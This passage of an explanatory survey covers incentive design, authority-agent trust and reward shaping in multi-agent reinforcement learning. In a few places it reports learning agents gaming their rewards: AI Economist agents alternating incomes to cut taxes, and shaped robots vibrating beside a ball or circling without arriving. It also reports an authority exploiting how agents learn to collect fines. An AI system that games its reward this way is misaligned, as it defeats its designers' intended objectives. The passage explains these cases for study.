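# Incentive design and trust between a central authority and learning agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

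## What is the authority, and what would it mean for a learning agent to trust it?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program, or *learning agent*, receives a numerical reward after it acts and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. When the agents have separate rewards, behaviour that earns one agent more reward may hurt the group, and even competent learners can settle into an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. One remedy is a central *authority* that observes the agents and adds its own rewards or penalties to the rewards from the environment. Other names for the authority in the literature are planner, principal, regulator and incentive designer.

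*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation among machines and people, places such a party among "centralized institutions", in which an authority shapes the rules and constraints on what participants do. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) lists reward shaping and mechanism design (writing rules under which agents benefit from behaving well) as common ways to get AI agents to cooperate, though it expresses doubt that full central coordination will be feasible at scale.

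Researchers have given much less attention to why the agents should rely on the authority. Balepur, Pei and Sundaram object in *Do You Trust the Process?* (2025) that much work using reinforcement learning to design public policy assumes that citizens will follow the policy. If they don't, the simulated results are wrong.

### Learning agents in a shared world

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a reward and reaches a new state. Its *policy* is its rule for picking actions, and the aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard method, Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each state.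 After every step, it moves the relevant estimate a small fraction of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the best value it expects from the new state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Only rewards change the estimates, which will matter when we discuss promises.

A *Markov game* puts several such agents into one environment. The next state depends on all of their actions, and each agent has its own reward. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) uses a Markov game called the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a three-by-three grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes the other agent lose 2. Both do well if each collects only its own colour, but they average zero if both take every coin they can.

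The environment gives agent $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the authority adds an incentive $b_i$, which can be positive or negative. The agent then learns from the total, $r_i + b_i$. In Baumann's version, the authority sees the state and the agents' actions before it chooses the incentives, and it can influence the agents only through those incentives. They change the agent's reward for an action but not the action's effect on the environment.

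The authority still has a great deal of power. Baumann points out that, with no limit on incentives, it can make any such game fully cooperative by giving each agent an extra reward equal to the sum of what all the others earn. Each agent's total then equals the group's total, so their interests no longer conflict. These extra rewards can be large, and much of the research is about getting the same result with smaller ones.

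### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which individually sensible choices can leave everyone worse off than cooperation would. Two small games show most of what an authority can and cannot do about social dilemmas. Both have two agents, two actions and a single state, so they are among the simplest Markov games. Each cell lists the row agent's payoff first.

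| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is a *dominant* action, meaning it gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. The agent gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the game with these payoffs and measures how far mutual cooperation is from equilibrium. An agent that deviates from it gains 2.

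Suppose the authority fines every defection by an amount $f$, so that $b_i = -f$ when agent $i$ defects and zero otherwise. A defector now gets $5 - f$ against a cooperator and $1 - f$ against another defector, while a cooperator still gets 3 or 0, respectively. Cooperating therefore gives a higher payoff against a cooperator when $f$ exceeds 2, and against a defector when $f$ exceeds 1. Any fine above 2 makes cooperation dominant, and if both agents then cooperate, neither is fined.

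Smaller fines are not proportionately effective. With a fine of 1.5, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, but the best reply to a cooperator is still to defect, so the stable outcomes are those in which one agent exploits the other. Baumann calls the two motives for defecting *greed*, the gain from exploiting a cooperator (2 in this game), and *fear*, the loss that an agent avoids by not being the lone cooperator (1). A fine lowers both by its own amount, and it has to push both below zero to make cooperation the best reply in either case.

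| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt involves no greed, since an agent whose partner hunts stag loses 1 by switching to hare. It does involve considerable fear, because hunting stag alone yields 0 while hunting hare yields 3. Stag is therefore the better choice only if the partner hunts stag with a probability above three quarters. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, a good one in which both agents hunt stag and a mediocre one in which both hunt hare.

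Learners may not reach an outcome even if it is an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán calls Nash equilibrium a good consistency condition and a bad target for convergence, and Baumann's experiments support this for a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs. He started two simple learners with a one-in-four chance of cooperating, and after 4,000 rounds without an authority the probability that both cooperated was 0.004 per cent. The same learners, started the same way, gave the same figure in the prisoner's dilemma, even though cooperation is stable in the stag hunt and unstable in the prisoner's dilemma.

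A fine on hare would have to exceed 3 to make stag dominant. The authority could instead offer insurance by promising 4 to any agent that hunts stag alone. Hunting stag then yields 4 whatever the partner does, while hunting hare yields 3, so stag is dominant. Both agents hunt stag, and because neither hunts alone, the authority never has to pay. But if an agent trusts the promise, its partner hunts hare, and the authority does not pay, the agent ends up with 3 less than it would have got from hunting hare.

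### Payments from outside and rewards built in

The source of $b_i$ matters for trust because a reward from another party depends on what that party continues to do. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a decentralised example, in which each agent learns a function that gives rewards directly to the other agents.

An *intrinsic reward* is a term that a designer adds to an agent's own learning signal. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) compares agents with and without this mechanism in a public goods game, where players choose whether to contribute to a common pot. Agents without it learn from the game's payoff, while agents with it learn from a signal that isn't just that payoff.

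A Q-learner updates on $r_i + b_i$, so a built-in bonus of 2 changes its estimates exactly as much as a payment of 2 does. But a payment may fail to arrive, or may have consequences the agent would rather avoid, and an agent built to do so can discount or refuse the offer. It cannot do this with its own intrinsic reward, which is part of the scale it uses to rank its actions. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the agent trusts anyone to deliver that reward, though one can ask whether the designer chose it well.

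Much of the experimental work falls in between. Baumann's authority is a separate party that picks new incentives at every step, so its incentives look like payments. But the setup guarantees that they reach the learner, which has no action for declining them. Experiments of this kind are good evidence of how well-chosen incentives affect learning, but they don't test whether an agent would accept the incentives if it could decline them.

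### What counts as trust in a program

Trust ordinarily means trust between people, and philosophers have mostly studied it in that sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives three conditions for it, which are that the one who trusts is vulnerable to the other party, relies on that party's competence, and relies on its willingness. Most philosophers hold that trust requires something beyond reliance, but they disagree about what. Annette Baier argues that it is the other party's goodwill, which is why misplaced trust can end in betrayal and not merely disappointment. Russell Hardin thinks the other party only needs its own interest in keeping the relationship going, though critics answer that this describes reliability rather than trust.

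It is hard to apply ideas like goodwill and betrayal to a payment rule and a table of estimates. A thinner notion of trust that leaves them out is probably the right one for programs, even if some philosophers would not call it trust. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) take a similar approach to people who use AI systems in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They treat trust as the belief that a particular contract will hold, combined with acceptance of vulnerability if it does not. By the same account, a learning agent can trust the authority only if it risks something by doing so, and saying that it trusts the authority is meaningless until someone has stated the contract.

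In operational terms, an agent trusts the authority to the extent that it relies on the authority's future conduct where that conduct could harm it. Suppose, for example, that the insured stag hunter puts the chance that its partner hunts stag at one half, and the chance that the authority would honour the promise at $p$. Hunting stag is worth $2 + 2p$ on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so the agent hunts stag only if $p$ is above one half. Here $p$ measures the agent's trust, and an observer can find upper and lower bounds on it by varying the terms of the promise and seeing when the agent switches between stag and hare.

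This calculation needs an agent that can represent a promise, and a plain Q-learner cannot. Suppose a Q-learner plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a partner that always cooperates. It considers only the payoff of each round, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. Its estimates have settled at 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. The authority then announces a fine of 3 for defecting. The announcement has no effect on the agent, because only rewards change its estimates. The agent defects, receives 2, and lowers its estimate for defecting from 5 to 4.7. After eleven fined defections, that estimate falls below 3 and the agent switches to cooperating. If the authority then abolishes the fine without announcing it, the agent keeps cooperating until it happens to try defection again. One unfined defection raises the estimate above 3, and the agent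 goes back to defecting.

This agent trusts the authority at most in the sense that it relies on the future resembling the past. Its estimates reflect what the authority used to do, but it has no belief about what the authority has promised to do. The insurance promise in the stag hunt shows why this is a limitation. If both agents already hunt stag, the insurance never pays out, so the promise doesn't affect their rewards. If both hunt hare, an agent learns of the insurance only by hunting stag alone and being paid.

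Other designs have more room for trust. An agent may have a model of the authority that includes something like the $p$ above, or it may be able to choose whether to take part. In simulations by Balepur and colleagues, an organisation offers a service, such as solar panels, to the members of a community. Each member accepts with a probability equal to its current trust, a number between 0 and 1. Refusal can then be observed, and the organisation cannot carry out its plan without acceptance.

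Agents can also learn to trust. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) adds a trust-based control rule to ordinary learners, and *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that Q-learners in a trust game come to trust when they give weight to both past experience and future returns. Both papers concern trust among the players, not trust in a central authority.

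### Trustworthiness and compliance

Trust is an attitude of the agent, while *trustworthiness* is the authority's disposition to act as the agents rely on it to act, whether or not they believe it will. Either can exist without the other. Agents may not trust an authority that always delivers the rewards it promises, because they have never seen it do so, and agents that have long been rewarded may trust an authority that is about to stop. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that a person's belief that a system will uphold a contract need not be connected to how trustworthy the system is. That literature calls trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it.

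By that standard, the Q-learner does better than one might expect. Its estimates change only in response to what the authority does, so its reliance has the right kind of cause. But in the example it responds eleven rounds late, and it learns nothing about actions it has stopped trying.

*Compliance* is a third thing, and the easiest to observe. An agent complies when it does what the authority is aiming for, whatever its reason. An agent that cooperates because it expects a fine of 3 complies, and so does an agent with a built-in preference for cooperation, even if it has no dealings with the authority. An agent can also trust the authority without complying. Suppose the authority announces a fine of 1 and the agent fully believes it. Defecting against a cooperator still pays 4 after the fine, while cooperating pays 3, so the agent defects.

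High cooperation in an experiment is therefore weak evidence of trust. It is still some evidence, because an agent that cooperates gets 0 if the other defects, and it accepts that risk partly because it expects the authority to deter the other agent with fines too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who monitors and constrains another party closely enough is no longer trusting that party. *Commitment-enhancing tools in centipede games* adopts a related distinction from Yamagishi and Yamagishi between general trust and *assurance-based trust*, which belongs to relationships of high social certainty where people expect to keep dealing with each other. An agent that can verify every payment in advance needs very little trust of any kind, and it would be odd to count that as a failure.

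### What an agent may rely on the authority to do

Trust is usually trust in someone to do a particular thing, which Hardin puts as "A trusts B to do X." When A is a learning agent and B is the authority, X can be at least three different things, and the authority may do any one of them without the others.

The most obvious form of trust is expecting the authority to do what it announced, which means fining every defector and paying out the insurance money. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* treats the inability to make credible promises or threats as a separate cause of failed cooperation that better information does not fix. Models in which the learner receives the incentive by construction leave this problem out.

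An agent may also rely on the authority not to exploit the way it learns. Suppose the authority pays the Q-learner with the cooperative partner a bonus of 4 for cooperating, then stops once the agent's estimate for cooperating reaches 7. The agent cooperates for seven more rounds without the bonus before that estimate falls below the 5 it expects from defecting. If the authority never announced how long the bonus would last, it has broken no promise and has only used what it knows about how the agent updates its estimates. Useful authorities need the same knowledge. Baumann's planner anticipates how each agent will change its policy in the next learning step, an approach he adapted from LOLA, a method by which one player shapes another's learning to its own advantage.

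The remaining object of trust is the authority's purpose. Baumann's planner maximises *social welfare*, the sum of what the agents earn from the environment. This suits every agent in the two small games, but Baumann notes that maximising the sum sometimes leaves an individual worse off than it would be with no agreement. Other authorities have aims of their own. In the model of Balepur and colleagues, the organisation has a parameter, hidden from the people it serves, for how willing it is to lower the quality of a service to save resources.

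The prisoner's dilemma shows how bad this can get if the authority can keep the fines. A fine above 2 would make both agents cooperate, so the authority would collect nothing. A fine of 0.9 leaves defection dominant, so both agents defect in every round and the authority collects 1.8 per round. The authority announces the fine truthfully, always levies it and never exploits the agents' learning, yet each agent gets 0.1 per round instead of the 1 it would get with no authority.

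## How does an authority learn which behaviour to reward and punish?

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a line of algebra shows that any fine over 2 works. Most environments don't come with a table of payoffs. The authority may not know which actions count as cooperation, and it can judge an incentive only by what the agents do after they have learned to respond to it. Researchers therefore usually make the authority a learner too.

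One shortcut is to give every agent the group's average reward, but this works badly when earning reward takes effort. If four workers pool their income and divide it equally, each puts in all of its own effort but keeps only a quarter of what that effort earns, so it works less. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites low productivity under equal sharing as a reason to look for better incentives.

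### Two levels of learning

An agent's policy has adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, such as the weights of a neural network. Call agent $i$'s parameters $\theta_i$, and call the parameters of the authority's incentive rule $\eta$. While the rule stays fixed, each agent tries to maximise its own discounted reward, incentives included:

$$\max_{\theta_i} \; J^i(\theta;\eta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_{i,t} + b_{i,t}(\eta)\big)\Big]$$

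Here $\gamma$ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. The authority has its own measure of success, $R^A$, which is usually some version of social welfare, and it may also bear a cost $\psi$ for the incentives it hands out:

$$\max_{\eta} \; J^A(\theta(\eta)) - \psi(\eta), \qquad J^A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R^A_t\Big]$$

The problem is difficult because the incentives, apart from their cost, affect the authority's objective only through $\theta(\eta)$, the policies that the agents learn in response. This makes it a *bilevel optimisation* problem, in which one maximisation is nested inside another. Game theorists call it a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond.

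Ideally the authority would fix its rule $\eta$, let the agents finish learning, measure the result and then change $\eta$. Reinforcement learners need a great deal of experience each time this is repeated, so Yang and colleagues have the authority adjust $\eta$ after every update the agents make.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Suppose each agent learns by gradient ascent, meaning that it moves its parameters a small distance in the direction that raises its own reward fastest. With step size $\alpha$, its parameters after one update are

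$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_i} J^i(\theta;\eta)$$

The old parameters $\theta_i$ are already fixed, but the step depends on $\eta$, because the incentives are part of the reward the agent is climbing. The authority can therefore ask how welfare under the *new* policies would change if it had set slightly different incentives. The chain rule gives the answer:

$$\nabla_\eta \big[J^A(\theta') - \psi(\eta)\big] = \sum_i \big(\nabla_\eta \theta_i'\big)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_i'} J^A(\theta') - \nabla_\eta \psi(\eta), \qquad \nabla_\eta \theta_i' = \alpha \nabla_\eta \nabla_{\theta_i} J^i(\theta;\eta)$$

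Each term of the sum multiplies the effect of the incentives on agent $i$'s updated policy by the effect of that policy on welfare. Differentiating through another learner's update produces a *meta-gradient*, and Yang and colleagues call their method MetaGrad. It is a centralised version of the approach in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, where the agents reward one another.

The prisoner's dilemma with a fine $f$ for defecting is a small example of the calculation. The two agents cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The first agent's expected payoff changes with $p$ at the rate $f - 1 - q$, so a learning step of size 0.1 changes $p$ to $p + 0.1(f - 1 - q)$, and the second agent's step has the same form. The authority wants to raise the sum of the payoffs before fines, which is $2 + 3p + 3q - 2pq$.

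If both agents start at a probability of 0.5 and there is no fine, the step lowers both probabilities to 0.35. A fine of size $f$ would leave each one $0.1f$ higher. At 0.35, welfare rises by 2.3 per unit of either probability, so the look-ahead gradient is $2 \times 0.1 \times 2.3 = 0.46$. This is positive, so the authority raises the fine. An authority that looked only at the current round would get a gradient of zero, because fines don't count towards welfare and the agents' current probabilities are already fixed.

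Looking ahead in this way requires the authority to know a lot about the agents. It needs each agent's policy parameters, gradients and learning rule so that it can run a replica of the agent's update and work out how the incentives changed its learning. The agent's reward also has to vary smoothly with the incentive. To estimate the effect on welfare, the authority uses new experience collected after the agents update their policies. Few companies would give a regulator their models' weights. Yang and colleagues suggest that the authority could instead fit a substitute model to each agent's observed behaviour, as earlier work has done, but their own experiments use the real parameters.

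MetaGrad's first test was Escape Room, a small game in which an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but only if a set number of other agents pull a lever and lose 1 each. The authority can add up to 2 to an agent's reward, and whatever it adds is subtracted from its own score. With five agents, two of whom must pull the lever, the best possible score is just under 26, which is 30 for three exits, minus 2 for the lever pulls and slightly over 2 for the incentives. MetaGrad reached that score, and it also reached the optimum of about 40 with ten agents and five lever-pullers. In a two-agent version, the authority learned to give the lever-puller slightly more than 1 and the other agent nothing.

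Baumann's planner had already looked one step ahead in games with a single state, but it became numerically unstable when Yang and colleagues extended it to Escape Room. An authority trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search that tuned the settings. The authority's reward in an episode (one complete play of the game) contains no information about the incentives it chose in that episode, because they take effect only after the agents have learned from them. This makes learning very hard in Escape Room, where an incentive below 1 changes nothing and the authority therefore has no partial success to build on.

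MetaGrad also did well in a two-agent version of Cleanup. In this game, apples grow faster when an agent clears away waste, but the agent that cleans leaves the apples to others. One agent learned to clean for the incentives while the other collected apples. An authority trained with ordinary reinforcement learning failed to reward cleaning properly, and both agents kept competing for apples.

### Doing without the agents' parameters

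An authority that can simulate the agents can choose incentives without analysing how they learn. *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) treats the agents' learning as a black box. The authority picks a candidate incentive, trains simulated agents until their behaviour settles, and records how well the result serves its objective. It then chooses the next candidate using Bayesian optimisation, a search method for quantities that take a lot of time or computation to measure. The method uses the results so far to estimate how the objective varies across all possible incentives, and tries the candidate with the largest expected improvement.

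Yang and colleagues rejected this slow procedure as too resource-intensive. Mguni and colleagues use it because simultaneous updates by the authority and the agents generally aren't guaranteed to converge. They can guarantee convergence only for *Markov potential games*, where a single function gives what any agent gains or loses by changing its policy alone. Many models of road traffic and shared resources have this property.

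The prisoner's dilemma also has a potential function, with the value 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 when only one agent defects and 3 for mutual defection. When one agent switches its action, the change in potential equals that agent's gain. A fine of 2.5 for each defection changes the three values to 0, −0.5 and −2. Mutual cooperation now has the highest potential, and self-interested learners move towards it. In a potential game, the authority therefore looks for incentives that give the highest potential to the outcome it wants.

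In the main demonstration, agents route traffic through a network of 8 junctions and 13 roads modelled on part of London. Each agent tries to minimise its own journey, and together they congest the most attractive roads. After 150 rounds of search, the authority had found three roads to toll, and total welfare rose considerably. The authority needed to know the agents' objectives (here, short journeys) or have a good proxy for them, but it did not need their gradients. It also needed a simulator, because few cities would agree to test 150 toll systems on real traffic.

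*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) proposes a regulator that stores what the agents observed, did and received. From these data, it estimates what each action is worth to the group, to the agent without incentives, and to the agent with them. It then adjusts the incentives until the action that is best for the group is also best for the self-interested agent. Where the same action is already best for both, training discourages the regulator from adding incentives.

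In the prisoner's dilemma, this means a fine above 2. MetaGrad looks for the incentive that will push these particular learners in the right direction next. IQ-Flow's regulator instead looks for rewards that would make any competent selfish learner cooperate, so it needs neither the agents' parameters nor their learning rule.

Guresti and colleagues report better results than MetaGrad in Escape Room and two-player Cleanup. They also trained the regulator in advance on Cleanup and found that new agents learned significantly better under its incentives than with a shared reward. This result is useful because a shared reward removes all conflict between the agents. But two-player Cleanup is a small test, and the regulator still has to see every agent's actions and rewards.

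### The AI Economist

The best-known learned authority is the tax planner in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues), which uses ordinary reinforcement learning and has no model of how its agents learn. The figures that follow come from the April 2020 preprint. *Science Advances* published a later version in 2022.

Four agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps, gathering wood and stone. They can sell these materials for coins or use them to build houses, and each house earns between 11.3 and 22.2 coins depending on the builder's skill. An agent's utility rises with its coins, at a diminishing rate, and falls with the labour it has spent. Without taxes, the agents came to specialise, with the two least skilled gathering and selling materials and the most skilled buying materials and building houses. Incomes across the four agents were very unequal.

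The planner divides the 1,000 steps into ten tax periods. At the start of each period, it sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, which are scaled down from the 2018 US federal income tax brackets. A marginal rate applies only to the part of an income within its bracket. Everyone faces the same schedule, and at the end of each period the simulation collects the tax and shares the revenue equally.

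The planner tries to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is

$$1 - \text{Gini} \times \frac{N}{N-1}$$

for $N$ agents, where the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. This gives 1 when all agents hold the same amount and 0 when one agent holds everything. Forty coins divided equally among four agents score 40, forty coins split between only two of them score about 13, and forty coins in one agent's hands score nothing. Labour doesn't appear in the formula. The agents dislike work, but the planner's score would not improve if they could earn the same coins with less of it.

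Training was delicate because the planner and the agents each kept changing the problem the other had to solve. Early in training the planner sets more or less random tax rates, and an agent that faces a very high rate may learn to avoid work that would normally pay. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes first, then introduced the planner and gradually raised the cap on its rates from 10 to 100 per cent. They also rewarded the planner for varying its choices so that it would continue to explore.

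They compared the result with three baselines: no taxes, the actual US rates, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings react to tax. The learned policy scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez formula, which was the best of the three baselines. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. Its rates followed no simple pattern, but were higher than the baselines' on the largest incomes and lower on those just below. The least skilled agents received a net subsidy.

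The agents also learned to game the tax by alternating between high and low income. This lowers their total tax whenever higher income faces a lower marginal rate. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins and 10 per cent on anything above. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax, while one that earns 200 in one period and nothing in the next pays 60. The agents did this under both the Saez formula and the learned policy, and the learned policy still outperformed the formula.

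Zheng and colleagues then tested a fixed version of a learned schedule on people recruited online, who played a simplified game without trade for real money. The schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and only its advantage over no taxes was statistically significant. It significantly beat all three baselines on a different measure that gives more weight to poorer players. These results are encouraging for a schedule learned entirely from simulated agents, although the experimenters had to shrink the income brackets by a factor of three because people earned less than the agents. They declined to recommend the schedule for a real economy.

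The 16 per cent advantage has been hard to reproduce. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the core of the system on a smaller map with shorter episodes. Their version of the planner, trained in similar gradual stages, never settled at a higher score than the US federal rates. They suspect that the extra training stages are hard to tune. Their experiment had only four runs per method and a changed environment, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the result depended on careful tuning.

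MetaGrad did better than both the rebuilt planner and the US tax rates when all agents learned from scratch. With pre-trained agents, it showed a weakness of looking only one step ahead. By episode 1,300 it was taxing the skilled agents heavily, which raised equality at once but hurt productivity only later, so its welfare score rose sharply at first. The skilled agents then learned that high earnings were no longer worth the effort, and productivity collapsed, reaching its lowest point near episode 8,900. The authority lowered its rates and the economy recovered, but only after thousands of episodes of bad policy.

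### Several governments at once

All of these economies have a single authority. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each group of households its own government, and the governments compete for capital. Capital flows from groups whose capital tax is above the average to groups whose tax is below it. Each government maximises the logarithm of its group's output multiplied by an equality term, which is similar to the AI Economist's objective.

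Training again introduces difficulties slowly. Each government keeps its policy fixed for several simulated years, which gives households time to respond, and capital becomes fully mobile only after 1,000 training episodes. Households see their government's current policy before they decide how much to work and save.

With two groups, the method produced 4.1 per cent more output than a standard algorithm in which every agent learns independently. Income inequality was 5.0 per cent lower, and household consumption was 4.8 per cent lower. Two other standard methods came within 1 per cent of the new method's output, which makes the gain less impressive. With five groups, the new method had the least inequality and the highest consumption of the four methods compared, but also the lowest output. Guo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and don't claim that their method is better on every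 measure.

Research on learned taxation has moved from a single planner to competing ones. The methods still depend on staged training, and researchers still measure success within their own simulations.

### Norms and fines

A norm forbids an action and sets the consequence for doing it, whereas taxes and bonuses only change the action's reward. In *Centralized norm enforcement in mixed-motive multiagent reinforcement learning* (2022), Cheang, Brandão and Sichman trained a regulator to set norms for five agents that draw on a common resource, like fishers sharing a lake.

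The resource grows fastest at 25,000 units, half of the environment's capacity. At that level it replaces 3,750 units each time all five agents have had a turn, or 750 per agent. Each agent can take up to 1,500 per turn, and if they all do so, they soon exhaust the resource. The regulator announces a limit $l$ and a fine multiplier $\lambda$. An agent that takes $c$ units, where $c$ is above the limit, pays a fine of $(c - l)(\lambda + 1)$ out of what it took. It therefore keeps

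$$c - (c - l)(\lambda + 1) = l - \lambda(c - l)$$

With a limit of 750 and a multiplier of 1, an agent that takes 1,000 units keeps only 500. Any multiplier above zero leaves an agent worse off in that turn if it breaks the limit, whatever the other agents do.

The regulator sees how much of the resource remains and how recent growth compares with recent consumption. Its reward is the agents' total consumption while its rule is in force. Without the regulator, the agents exhausted the resource early in every episode. They did the same at first with the regulator, but around episode 500 it learned that a lower limit led to higher total consumption. By the end of training, consumption had come fairly close to the benchmark of 750,000 units per episode, which the agents would reach by taking exactly the maximum growth every time.

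*Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, a follow-up by Cheang, José and Sichman, varied the fine and the time between rule changes. Fine multipliers of 2 and 3 led to higher consumption than multipliers of 0.5 and 1. In theory, all four make violations unprofitable, so the difference probably comes from learning. A larger fine is a clearer signal to an agent that is still learning the value of its actions. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier brought no noticeable benefit.

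Regulators that could change the rule more often generally did better, since they could step in before the resource collapsed. But the most active one, which acted every 50 steps, reached about 600,000 units and then lost about a third of that before the end of training. Cheang and colleagues attribute the drop to an instability in the learning algorithm. If so, agents that rely on a learning regulator are exposed to failures in its training, even when its objective is exactly what they want.

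### What the designs assume about the authority

These authorities differ in what they are after, in how much they see, and in how long they leave a rule alone.

| Authority | What it maximises | What it observes | How long a rule lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Total reward less the cost of incentives, or equality times productivity | State, actions, and the agents' parameters and gradients | One learning update |
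| Mguni and colleagues | Total welfare, or a target pattern of behaviour | Simulated outcomes, plus a proxy for the agents' goals | One full training run |
| Guresti and colleagues | The group's total reward from the environment | The agents' observations, actions and rewards | Until the next incentive update |
| Zheng and colleagues | Equality times productivity | Map, market and coins, but not skill or labour | One tax period |
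| Guo and colleagues | Log output times equality | Wages, averages for rich and poor households, rivals' last policies | Several simulated years |
| Cheang and colleagues | Total consumption | Resource level and recent sustainability | One fixed period |

Most of the objectives in the table are some form of social welfare, but the researchers chose them, and the algorithms could just as readily maximise something else. Mguni and colleagues give an example of a taxi firm that wants freelance drivers to position themselves where its customers are, which may not suit the drivers. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could use a future version of their system to increase inequality and hide behind its output, and Cheang and colleagues ask what happens if the regulator's designer has bad incentives.

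The designs also assume that the authority's information is accurate. Economists who study mechanism design worry about whether participants will report their preferences truthfully. Yang and colleagues argue that this concern mostly doesn't apply to their setting, partly because everyone may already know the payoffs in a social dilemma, and partly because an agent's preferences are its reward function, which the authority keeps changing. Their argument is reasonable in a simulator that records every reward, but it would be much less so for IQ-Flow's regulator in an open system, where companies might supply the data about their own agents and could profit from altering that data.

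Finally, the authority always applies its current rule. The software levies the listed tax on every income, and in the commons it fines every agent that exceeds the limit. Agents in both environments can see the rule in force, which the plain Q-learner described earlier could not, and they learn from experience how it affects them. But the authority never fails to apply a rule it has announced, so they have no reason to form anything like the probability $p$ that the insured stag hunter assigned to the authority keeping its promise. The authority also commits to a rule only for the current period. If an agent in the AI Economist gathers wood now to build three periods later, its payoff depends on tax rates that the planner has not yet chosen.

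## Does reward shaping change what the agents are trying to achieve?

A learner receives an authority's incentives as ordinary reward, so it no longer maximises reward from the environment alone. An agent's *environment return* is the discounted sum of its environment rewards $r_i$. Its *shaped return* also includes the incentives $b_i$, and this is what the learner tries to raise. The authority tries to raise its *welfare measure*, which is usually some combination of all the agents' environment rewards.

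A report that "reward went up" is ambiguous unless it specifies which reward. Suppose an authority pays an agent 3 each time it defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Both agents defect and each collects 4 per round, which is more than the 3 they would get from cooperating without an authority. The shaped return has risen, but the environment return is only 1 each and total welfare is at its lowest. Similarly, the AI Economist's 16 per cent advantage is in the planner's own measure, which ignores labour, so we can't infer from it whether the agents were better off by their own utility.

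### Shaping that cancels out

Researchers first used reward shaping to speed up learning, not to change agents' goals. A football robot that receives a reward only when it scores may play for a very long time before it learns which of its actions helped. A designer can add small rewards along the way, but these can teach the wrong behaviour. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) describes some well-known cases. A football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate, and a simulated cyclist rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles and never arrived.

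Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a remedy in 1999. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and the agent receives an extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. The cyclist earns something by moving to a state of higher potential and loses it by moving back, so riding in circles gains nothing.

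The proof is short. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts exactly the same amount. Only the two ends of the sum survive. The starting state is fixed before the agent does anything, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy.

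The other term, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, approaches zero if the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode does end, the agent's actions may determine which state it ends in, so the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero.

In a corridor of three rooms with potentials 0, 5 and 8, followed by a goal with potential 0, an agent that walks straight through receives shaping rewards of 4.5, 2.2 and −8 if the discount factor is 0.9. Discounted to the start, these are 4.5, 1.98 and −6.48, which add up to zero. If a time limit ends the episode after two steps and the designer forgets to reset the potential to zero, the agent keeps a discounted reward of 6.48 for reaching the last room, and it may prefer this to a real reward somewhere else. Forbes and colleagues credit Marek Grzes with working out in 2017 that the potential must be reset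 when an episode ends.

### What happens to the equilibria

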